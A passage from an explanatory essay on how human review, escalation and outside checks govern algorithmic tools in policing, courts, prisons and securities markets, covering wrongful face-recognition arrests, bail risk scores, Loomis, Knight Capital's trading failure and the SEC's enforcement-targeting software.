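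Average accuracy can hide selective adherence, so the agency should send different reviewers the same file with only the claimant's name or background changed. If they correct an error for one claimant but not for another, the review is adding unfairness even if overall accuracy improves. The agency should set the standard reviewers must meet before it sees the results, and if they fall short, it should stop citing their review as a reason to trust the program.

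## What would such a chain look like in policing, courts and prisons?

Many people review a criminal case before anyone goes to prison, and they do not all answer to the same superior. In police forces, prosecutors' offices and prisons, a commander, chief prosecutor or warden can tell a subordinate to decide differently. Judges have no such superior. A chief judge can assign cases but cannot tell a colleague whom to release, and a higher court can change a decision only if someone brings the case to it.

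The table follows a typical American case, with some British tools where they fill a gap.

| Stage | Example of a tool | Who decides | Who supervises | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police lead | Face recognition | Detective | Police commanders | Any supervisor |
| Arrest | The same match | Officer, often with a judge's warrant | Police commanders | A judge, who can order release |
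| Charge | Harm Assessment Risk Tool (Durham, England) | Prosecutor, or police for some minor offences | Chief prosecutor | The prosecutor, or a judge who dismisses the charge |
| Bail | Public Safety Assessment | Judge or magistrate | Nobody directs the decision | The same judge or a higher court |
| Sentence | COMPAS | Judge | Nobody directs the decision | Appeal court |
| Prison | COMPAS | Prison staff | Warden and prisons department | Internal appeal; sometimes a court |
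| Parole | COMPAS | Parole board | Varies by state | The board; a court, mostly on procedure |

The first decision is whether to investigate. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) describes a tool that Kent Police used for minor assaults and public order offences. An officer answered eight questions, and the tool recommended investigating, closing the case until more evidence appeared, or sending it to a supervisor. The third option is a built-in escalation rule. The Durham tool helped police decide who could avoid a charge by completing a four-month programme. Police offered the programme to people the tool rated as medium risk.

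### How a match became an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later a detective sent a still from the video for a face recognition search, which compares a face with a database of photographs and lists the people who look most similar. The Michigan State Police ran the search and returned a photo from an expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

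Williams's lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the state police report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. They also allege that the state had a newer licence photo of Williams, which the search had not returned as a likely match. The city later settled without admitting liability.

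A second detective put Williams's current photo in a lineup with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief in person, but the detective showed the photos to a security contractor who had only watched the same video. Police had told her about the match, and she picked Williams while comparing the photos with a still from the video.

The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. He called the match a "hit" and did not mention that the witness had never seen the thief. No supervisor from his own chain of command was in the office, so he got a signature from a sergeant in timekeeping with no experience of investigations. A prosecutor and then a magistrate approved the request without receiving the video. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

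A supervisor, a prosecutor and a judge stood between the match and the arrest, but all three worked from the detective's account, much as the lawyer and commander in a targeting cycle may work from the same file. The prosecutor and the judge were outside the police hierarchy and could have refused the request. They had little reason to, because it left out the facts that made the identification weak.

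The lineup also added less evidence than it seemed to. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls a lineup built on a match "rigged", because a computer has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of matches name the right person and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 40% to 84%. If the software chose the innocent suspect for his resemblance, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt only to 57%.

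### What Detroit now requires

The settlement appears in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), with the new police rules attached. They put several steps between a match and an arrest:

1. Police may search only a still image, and only when investigating a listed violent crime or a serious home invasion. A shoplifting case like Williams's no longer qualifies.
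2. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on the match. Their report has to describe any flaws in the image and give the number of other photos of the same person in the database.
3. A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime before a photo lineup. Only a real eyewitness may take part, and the officer who runs it must not know who the suspect is. Nobody may tell the witness about the match.
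4. An arrest or warrant request needs further reliable evidence beyond the match and the lineup. Two commanding officers must approve it in writing.
5. If prosecutors file charges, police must give them the search reports.

The fourth step is the most valuable because commanding officers now have to see evidence that does not depend on a face, such as phone location data or DNA. Signatures alone could have failed again. The reports in the fifth step may also reach defence lawyers, who have the strongest reason to look for mistakes in them.

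The rules have outside checks too. Police report their searches every week to the Board of Police Commissioners, which must approve any change to the policy. They also had to audit arrests from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a match, and tell prosecutors about any made without independent evidence. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the agreement and the police may not propose weaker rules. The city also agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

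### Why a supervisor may not help

In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its face recognition system had identified a banned customer. The man, Jason Killinger, was carrying a driving licence in another name. The officer noticed the conflict and phoned his sergeant, as an escalation protocol would require. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that police could identify him by his fingerprints. The department had no policy on these matches, so the sergeant, though more senior, had no better rule to apply.

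A facial recognition match identified Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, as a suspect in a series of bank thefts in 2025. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, but police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant, according to her lawsuit as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. If Fargo's detective had been required to tell the judge that West Fargo had declined to seek charges, the judge would have had a good reason to ask for more evidence.

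A researcher at the Policing Project quoted in the same article knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States based on face recognition. The true number is probably higher, since police sometimes avoid recording their use of AI, according to an ACLU lawyer. Warrant requests can also omit it. Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest in Florida, alleges that the lead investigator left out evidence that would have cleared him (Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*).

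On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had matched him to a man who tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the sworn complaint said only that the detective had found the photo with investigative tools. Osorio spent 15 days in custody in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

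The judge held that the Constitution does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. Police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling matters because it makes the person who signs financially answerable. But the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow him. Florence's own policy already said that a match could not establish probable cause, but it did not prevent this arrest.

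### The European rules

The EU's AI Act treats live searches and searches of recorded images differently. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act.

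Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or an independent authority must authorise it in advance. This provides an external check before any harm occurs. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

The rules for recorded images are weaker. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect will need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The search that produced Williams's name would probably fall within that exception.

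The Act also requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake does the most harm.

An amending law postponed the two-person rule and the rules on recorded images from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

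Detroit's rule on evidence seems a better safeguard against a wrongful arrest than Europe's two-person rule. A lookalike can fool two careful people, since both are comparing the same two faces. The European Act forbids police to base a decision that harms someone solely on a search result, but a bad lineup could count as the additional evidence. Europe is stricter about the search itself, because Detroit doesn't require an outsider to authorise it.

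### From a score to a bail recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a points table based on nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and includes a warning flag for violence.

A 21-year-old with no convictions, another charge pending and one missed court date last year would get three points out of seven on the first scale, one for the pending charge and two for the missed date. On the second scale, the same defendant would get six out of thirteen, with two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge and one for the missed date. Both totals convert to a score of 4.

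Local officials draw up a grid that turns each pair of a defendant's scores into a recommendation, such as release with a text reminder or release with weekly supervision. The same defendant can therefore get different advice in two counties. Choosing the grid is an act of command in the sense used for the benefits agency, and a judge who follows it is partly applying the policy of the officials who drew it.

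Judges can always override the recommendation. In New Jersey, a judge who sets release terms that contradict it must explain why in the order. Kentucky's 2011 reform also required a reason, but a few words were enough. A later reviewer learns almost nothing from an entry such as "flight risk", because the score was already supposed to measure that. A useful record would identify the specific fact the score didn't account for.

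### What happened when judges used the scores

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in June 2011, using an older tool. Release without money bail became the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only 29% were. The law changed the type of bail judges set but raised releases only slightly. Judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose a little.

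Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a stronger effect in the same state. Judges had seen risk scores before the reform, but afterwards they also got a lenient recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. Albright compared cases near the cut-off to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in these cases. Albright suggests that it reduced the blame judges risked for mistakes, because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

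The two Kentucky studies conflict less than they seem to. Stevenson looked at all cases and at who actually left jail, while Albright looked at borderline cases and the terms judges set. A recommendation can sway an undecided judge and still leave most of the system unchanged. Albright's explanation also complicates accountability, because a recommendation that protects judges from blame makes them less answerable for their decisions.

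Neither study shows whether overrides improve decisions. That is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated it for a US city using differences between judges. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found that the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

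Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the assessment in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. A later analysis of the trial found that the recommendations did not make decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge.

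This last result is the one that conflicts with Angelova and colleagues' findings. Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Angelova and colleagues evaluated only the overrides, whereas the Wisconsin team evaluated all the decisions, including many where the judge and the algorithm agreed. The places, tools and judges also differed. Together, the studies do not support a general rule that judges should follow the score, or the belief that a right to override makes a poor score safe. A court would have to test its own judges with its own tool.

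### Loomis and its warnings

Sentencing judges sometimes see a score as well. In 2013 Eric Loomis was convicted in Wisconsin of two offences linked to a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The program's developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his answers and his scores but not how the scores were calculated. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

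In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also have to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores compare the defendant with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated them for Wisconsin;
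- some studies suggest that the scores rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often;
- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- its makers designed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2017 argued that these warnings would do little, because they tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. A judge who reads that the scores may be unfair to minorities cannot work out from that whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should be a 6. The warnings are also identical in every file, and may have as little effect as the "Verify" labels in Skitka's flight simulator.

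The duty to give independent reasons is better, because an appeal court can examine those reasons. But the court still cannot tell whether the score influenced the sentence, because a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence in the same criminal record.

### Statutes that name the human

A broader Virginia law, passed in 2025, requires the responsible official to make decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and prison supervision, and bars any such decision without a human decision-maker. It also preserves any legal right to challenge an AI tool's recommendation. The law establishes who decides and who is accountable, which are two of the five points in any chain of command. But it does not specify what the official must know or check, so a parole officer who reads only the score might still comply.

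Other states regulate the evidence. Under Maryland's 2024 law on face recognition, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Since 2019, Idaho has barred trade secret claims over pretrial risk tools and given defendants access to the data and calculations behind their own scores. That access would have helped Loomis more than the five warnings did. California has required police since January 2026 to disclose when AI wrote a report and to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can compare it with the version the officer signed.

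### Prison and parole

A military chain of command fits most easily in prisons, where staff use risk scores to choose a prisoner's security level or programmes, and a warden can correct a subordinate the same day. But parole boards decide on release, often using a score that prison staff prepared, so the people who rely on the score may work for a different body from those who can fix it.

That gap affected Glenn Rodríguez in New York. The parole board refused him parole despite an excellent prison record, after COMPAS rated him a high risk, the law professor Rebecca Wexler wrote in *The New York Times* in 2017. He found a wrong answer on his form, but because the formula was secret, he could not show how much it had changed his score. The board released him the year after it refused him.

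An escalation rule could have helped with little extra work. If a prisoner disputes a fact on the form, someone other than the official who filled it in should check it before the hearing, and the program should calculate the score with each version of the fact. The dispute can wait if both scores lead to the same recommendation, but otherwise the board needs to know that the recommendation depends on the disputed fact.

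### What could escalation add?

There is a strong case for requiring a supervisor's approval before police arrest someone on a match. An arrest is hard to undo, and there is usually time to get approval. Ten months passed between the match and Williams's arrest, yet the detective in his case would not wait a day for a supervisor from his own chain of command. The approving officer should have investigative experience and should see the images, the independent evidence and any refusal by another force. If no suitable officer is available, the default should be not to arrest on the match. Police can still act on other evidence of immediate danger.

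In courts, the trigger would be a judge's decision to detain someone whom the tool recommended releasing. A superior could not reverse the decision, but a legislature could give the defendant a right to a prompt hearing before another judge. Similarly, a defendant detained by a federal magistrate judge can already ask a district judge for prompt review of the order.

If judges in a county made 500 such overrides a year and each new hearing took half an hour, the hearings would take 250 hours of court time. If judges then released 100 people who would each have spent another 20 days in jail, that would avoid 2,000 days of detention, though some of those released might miss court or commit a crime.

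A hearing before a second judge needs new information, such as a letter from an employer or an address where the defendant can stay, and a lawyer with time to find it. If 90% of judges override the algorithm badly, as Angelova and colleagues estimate for one city, the second judge will probably be one of them. The hearing would also make detention more trouble for the first judge, who might release some people to avoid it. Albright's results suggest that judges respond to such burdens, so lawmakers should decide openly whether they want that effect.

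Courts could also give each judge a private record of how their overrides turned out. Sharing these records publicly might do more harm than keeping them private. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

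## How do securities markets and their regulator divide and check automated decisions?

A trading program may send thousands of orders in a second, too many for anyone to read before they take effect, so most of the checks on it have to be automatic too. People set the limits in advance, watch the results and are accountable for them afterwards.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, writes and enforces many of these rules. It also uses software to help choose which firms and traders to examine or investigate. The chains of command for trading programs and for the SEC's software need separate treatment because they fail differently. A faulty trading program can lose a fortune in minutes, but the failure soon becomes widely known. An SEC investigation can last for years, and a person whom the software wrongly singled out may never learn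 that it played a part.

### Limits that every order has to pass

Most investors reach a stock exchange through a broker. Some large customers send orders from their own computers under the broker's identification, and before 2010 some brokers let these orders through without checking them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, including those that let customers use their access.

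The broker's system must block an order before it leaves if the order would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is clearly wrong. For example, if a fund's program tries to buy 500,000 shares instead of 5,000, the broker's computer should reject the order without waiting for a person to review it.

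These controls must normally be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, because a customer who wants to trade quickly has a reason to loosen them. SEC staff guidance from 2014, summarised by the National Law Review, allows a broker to hand specific regulatory controls to a client by contract if the client is also a broker, is better placed to apply them, and is not trading for its own account.

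The firm must review its controls, including the limits applied before a trade, at least once a year. Its chief executive answers for the controls and must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

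Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

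In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. They reused a software flag that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on servers with the new code, but on a server with the old code it started Power Peg, which no longer had a way to detect when to stop.

| When | What happened | What the chain of command lacked |
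|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code | A second person to check the installation |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | A working trigger; Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
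| From 9:30 a.m. | The eighth server received customers' orders and kept sending new ones after filling them | A limit at the router's exit, such as a comparison of orders going out with orders coming in |
| Just after the opening | Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link between the limit and the router, so that trading would stop by itself |
| During the 45 minutes | Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading | A rule on when to disconnect the router |

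When the SEC announced the charges, it pointed out that the emails had come in time to fix the fault before the market opened. Later, the staff watching the position used a monitoring screen that did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technicians then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained the fault, so all eight servers could now run Power Peg, though reverting is a sensible response to most faulty updates. The technicians' job was to repair the router, and nobody had told them when to give up and disconnect it from the market.

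By the time the orders stopped, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have acted almost at once. A limit that low might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, but at that rate even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

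According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. That is probably right, although a second technician could also have missed a server. A program that compared the code on all eight servers would have been cheaper and more reliable, and a person would have been needed only if it found a difference.

### What did the chief executive's signature achieve?

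Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake but still treated it as a violation.

Correct wording would not have helped on 1 August. Before signing, the chief executive received a report with certificates from eight senior employees, who all believed that Knight was complying. They based this belief on reviews that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those controls worked. None of the reviews covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

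Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The certificate made the chief executive answerable for the controls, but it could not reveal a risk that nobody below him had examined.

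Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore almost all of that loss. It merged with a rival the following year.

A firm that risks its own money already has a strong reason to be careful, so the case for a rule rests on the harm to others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

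### The European kill function

EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require more of the safeguards that Knight lacked. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function, an emergency control that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function or have constant contact with someone who can.

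Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because its orders turned into trades so quickly. Another European requirement would have helped more. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat itself, and once it reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades on average for each customer order, so even a high limit would have stopped it early.

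The EU also requires firms to assess themselves every year. A firm's risk managers write a report on its algorithms and controls, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior managers approve it. The American certificate makes one person more clearly accountable, while the European procedure gives more people who might know about a fault a chance to report it. Both rely on the firm's own employees. A regulator could combine them by requiring the chief executive to sign the auditors' findings, including any faults the firm has not yet fixed.

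### When an exchange's own computers fail

*Regulation SCI* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) sets a separate escalation protocol for exchanges, clearing houses and the largest private trading venues to follow for their own systems. The regulation, whose initials stand for "systems compliance and integrity", covers disruptions, intrusions, and faults that make a system break the law or the venue's own rules.

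Each venue must designate the senior managers responsible for its systems and have a procedure for informing them quickly of a possible incident. When one of these managers has a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident has occurred, the venue must start to correct it and notify the SEC immediately. The venue must then send a written report within 24 hours and regular updates until the problem is solved. The final report must estimate how many parties lost money and how much they lost.

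The venue must also promptly inform the traders who may be affected, or all its members if the incident affects a critical system, such as the one that carries out trading halts. For incidents with little or no impact, the venue instead keeps records and submits quarterly summaries, so the SEC's staff don't have to read a separate report on every brief fault.

The 24 hours begin when a responsible manager has reason to conclude that something is wrong, not when the fault begins. A venue whose junior staff ignored warning emails, as Knight's did, could therefore tell the SEC more than 24 hours after the fault began and still meet the deadline. Prompt notice depends on the venue's internal escalation procedure. Objective, experienced reviewers must also assess the venue's systems every year, and their report goes to senior managers, the board and the SEC.

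Regulation SCI would not have applied to Knight, because it doesn't cover ordinary brokers. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023) proposed adding the largest ones, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and the regulation still excluded them in July 2026. The proposal cited observers who partly credited the regulation for the exchanges' resilience during the exceptionally heavy trading of March 2020. That is weak evidence for the regulation, because exchanges had also been improving their computers for business reasons.

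### Halts that nobody has to order

Markets also need a check on losses that come from many traders at once. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% in an afternoon before recovering most of the loss within minutes. The rules halted trading across the whole market only after a 10% fall, so trading continued even though some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators and exchanges then changed the halts to trigger sooner and added limits for single stocks.

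All US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 20% at any time, trading stops for the rest of the day.

Individual stocks have price bands around their average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for five minutes.

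The thresholds for these halts are public and fixed in advance, so no one has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading, and no one can lobby for an exception. The halts hurt people who need to sell immediately.

The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how far prices would have fallen without it. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, and traders struggled to price some funds when trading had stopped in the fund or in the shares it held. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts at 5% and 7% and suspended them after four days. The first halt may have encouraged investors to sell before the second because the two thresholds were so close together.

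Price bands could not have replaced Knight's own controls. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 affected stocks, Knight made more than a fifth of the trades and the price moved by more than 5%. In many of the others, there would have been little price movement to trigger a band while Knight's losses grew. The broker can see its own position and the exchange can see the price, so each has to enforce a different limit.

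### How does the SEC choose whom to look at?

The SEC cannot examine everyone it regulates. In 2018 it oversaw more than 13,200 investment advisers, along with thousands of brokers and funds. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes three tools that help it choose whom to examine. The paper relies partly on interviews with SEC staff in 2019, so the tools may have changed since then.

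Two of the regulator's tools, ARTEMIS and ATLAS, look for insider trading, which usually means buying or selling shares on important information that is not public. When a company's share price has moved sharply, software sorts its announcements by type, such as a takeover or a decision on a new drug, and flags those that may deserve attention. An examiner reviews the results and can request detailed trading records from brokers. ARTEMIS then looks for people with a pattern of suspicious trades, while ATLAS looks for first-time offenders.

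ATLAS learns what normal trading looks like from people who lost money on the event, since they probably had no inside information. It then flags people who made money on trades that do not fit that pattern. Suppose a dentist who usually buys a few shares each month makes a large bet on one company two days before a takeover. ATLAS might flag the trade, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the dentist had a tip or was lucky.

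The third tool reads the disclosure forms that investment advisers file and rates each adviser as high, medium or low risk. It learned from the past forms of advisers whom staff had referred for enforcement. Enforcement staff receive the high-risk cases, with an explanation of the weight the model gave each factor.

All three tools learn from earlier suspicions. The insider trading tools use only the records that staff had previously requested, not all trading in the market. If examiners spent years concentrating on small advisers, the disclosure tool's training data would contain many referrals of small advisers, and the tool might send examiners back to them and miss a fraud at a large firm. The US tax authority has historically reduced this problem by auditing some taxpayers at random, but Engstrom and Ho found no equivalent data at the SEC.

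At the time of the interviews, SEC enforcement staff could choose whether to use the tools, and many were not persuaded by a "high risk" label alone. They wanted to know which passage in the form had caused it, so the agency's technical staff worked on better explanations. This scepticism is a useful internal check, but the agency could remove it by making the tools compulsory.

### From a flag to a court

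None of these tools can punish anyone. A case that starts with a flag normally passes through five human steps:

1. Staff open an inquiry. They can ask for documents and interviews but cannot compel anyone to cooperate.
2. A formal order authorises named staff to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. If the recipient refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
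3. Before recommending charges, staff usually send a Wells notice, which tells the target what they plan to recommend. The target can reply in writing.
4. The commissioners vote on whether to bring the case or accept a settlement.
5. A judge decides the case if the parties don't settle. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2024, a defendant has had the right to a jury in federal court when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. Some other cases still go to a hearing inside the agency, with an appeal to the commissioners and then to a court.

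Authority over the second step has moved between the commissioners and the enforcement director. In 2009, after the SEC had missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the commissioners let the director issue formal orders so that investigations could move faster. The commissioners withdrew this power in March 2025 to align investigations more closely with their own priorities. Staff now need the commissioners' approval before they can issue subpoenas in a new investigation.

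This resembles a military decision to reserve engagement authority for a more senior officer. It may spare some people a costly investigation based on little evidence, and it makes the agency's leaders answerable for opening one. It also gives suspects more time to move money or delete messages, and political appointees more influence over whom the agency pursues. After the last Democratic commissioner left in January 2026, the three remaining were all Republicans.

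Approval adds little protection if the people who give it do not know where a case came from, as with Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. A request for a formal order should therefore state whether software picked the target and what evidence staff have found apart from the software's score.

In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced that targets of investigations would have at least four weeks to answer a Wells notice, and that staff should be more open about the evidence. The enforcement division added the four weeks to its manual in February 2026. These changes help targets dispute the charges, but by then the investigation is nearly over and the reason it began may no longer seem important.

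### Why a biased tool may never reach a judge

Engstrom and Ho argue that courts are unlikely to examine tools like these systematically, because American law protects an agency's choice of whom to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. There are exceptions, such as when Congress has made enforcement mandatory and set a standard for it, but such statutes are rare. Investors who lose money because a tool overlooked a dishonest adviser would therefore have little chance of challenging the tool in court.

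People whom a tool selects do not fare much better. Under *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), they cannot challenge the decision to start a case until the case ends. Suppose a tool wrongly rates an adviser as high risk, and she spends two years and $400,000 defending herself. If she wins, the courts do not treat her legal costs as an injury they can remedy. If she loses, a judge can regard any flaw in the tool as harmless, because she did break the law. Arguing that others did the same and escaped will not help her either, unless she can prove something like racial discrimination.

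Courts have good reasons for this restraint. An agency with limited staff has to choose which cases to pursue, and judges know less than its officials about which matter most. The software's failure to flag someone else is also a weak reason to let a guilty trader go free. But one biased tool can shift the agency's attention away from a whole class of offenders for years, and separate trials, each about one defendant's guilt, would not reveal the bias.

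Software could in principle make review easier, because a formula makes explicit the priorities that investigators would otherwise keep in their heads. But Engstrom and Ho point out that courts might find a simple tool clear enough to review and an opaque one too complex, which would give the agency a reason to choose the opaque one. Their interviews across the government confirmed that some officials had deliberately tried out AI where courts were unlikely to review it.

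### How could outsiders test the selection?

Congress or the courts could relax the presumption against review, but Engstrom and Ho expect that many bad tools would still escape review and that lawsuits would delay the agency's work. The agency could also publish a tool's design for public comment before using it, as agencies do with many regulations. Engstrom and Ho think this is less useful for enforcement tools than for tools that decide benefits, because it would help offenders avoid detection. Small advisers, unlike large banks, could not hire experts to study the formula.

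They also consider an oversight board of senior agency staff, academics and representatives of affected groups. It could examine whether a tool burdens some kinds of firm unfairly, without waiting for someone to sue. But it would take staff time, and its members might not learn enough about how a tool works in practice. If the agency appointed the members and could ignore their advice, the board would also be a form of supervision rather than an external check.

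One proposal is prospective benchmarking, in which an agency sets aside a random group of cases for people to decide without the software, then compares the results with cases where staff used it. At the SEC, investigators would fully investigate some cases without seeing risk scores. Differences between the two groups could reveal errors, bias or staff who simply follow the software. The method works even if a supplier keeps its formula secret, and it gives investigators regular practice without the tool.

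Benchmarking needs enough cases to be informative. If 1% of advisers were committing serious violations, a random group of 100 would contain only one on average. To find out what the tool misses, the SEC could also examine a random sample of the advisers it rates as low risk. If 300 examinations found no serious violations, the true rate among low-risk advisers would probably be below 1%, but a group of 10,000 such advisers could still include up to 100 offenders. The SEC would have 300 fewer examinations to use on more suspicious firms, but the results would also give the tool better data to learn from.

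The SEC's recent policy has focused on using more AI. In August 2025 it created a task force under its chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik, to speed up adoption across the agency. In the announcement, the SEC promised responsible use but set no test for tools that select enforcement targets. Federal rules for "high-impact" AI apply when a program's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects, so an agency could argue that they don't cover a tool that only suggests where to look.

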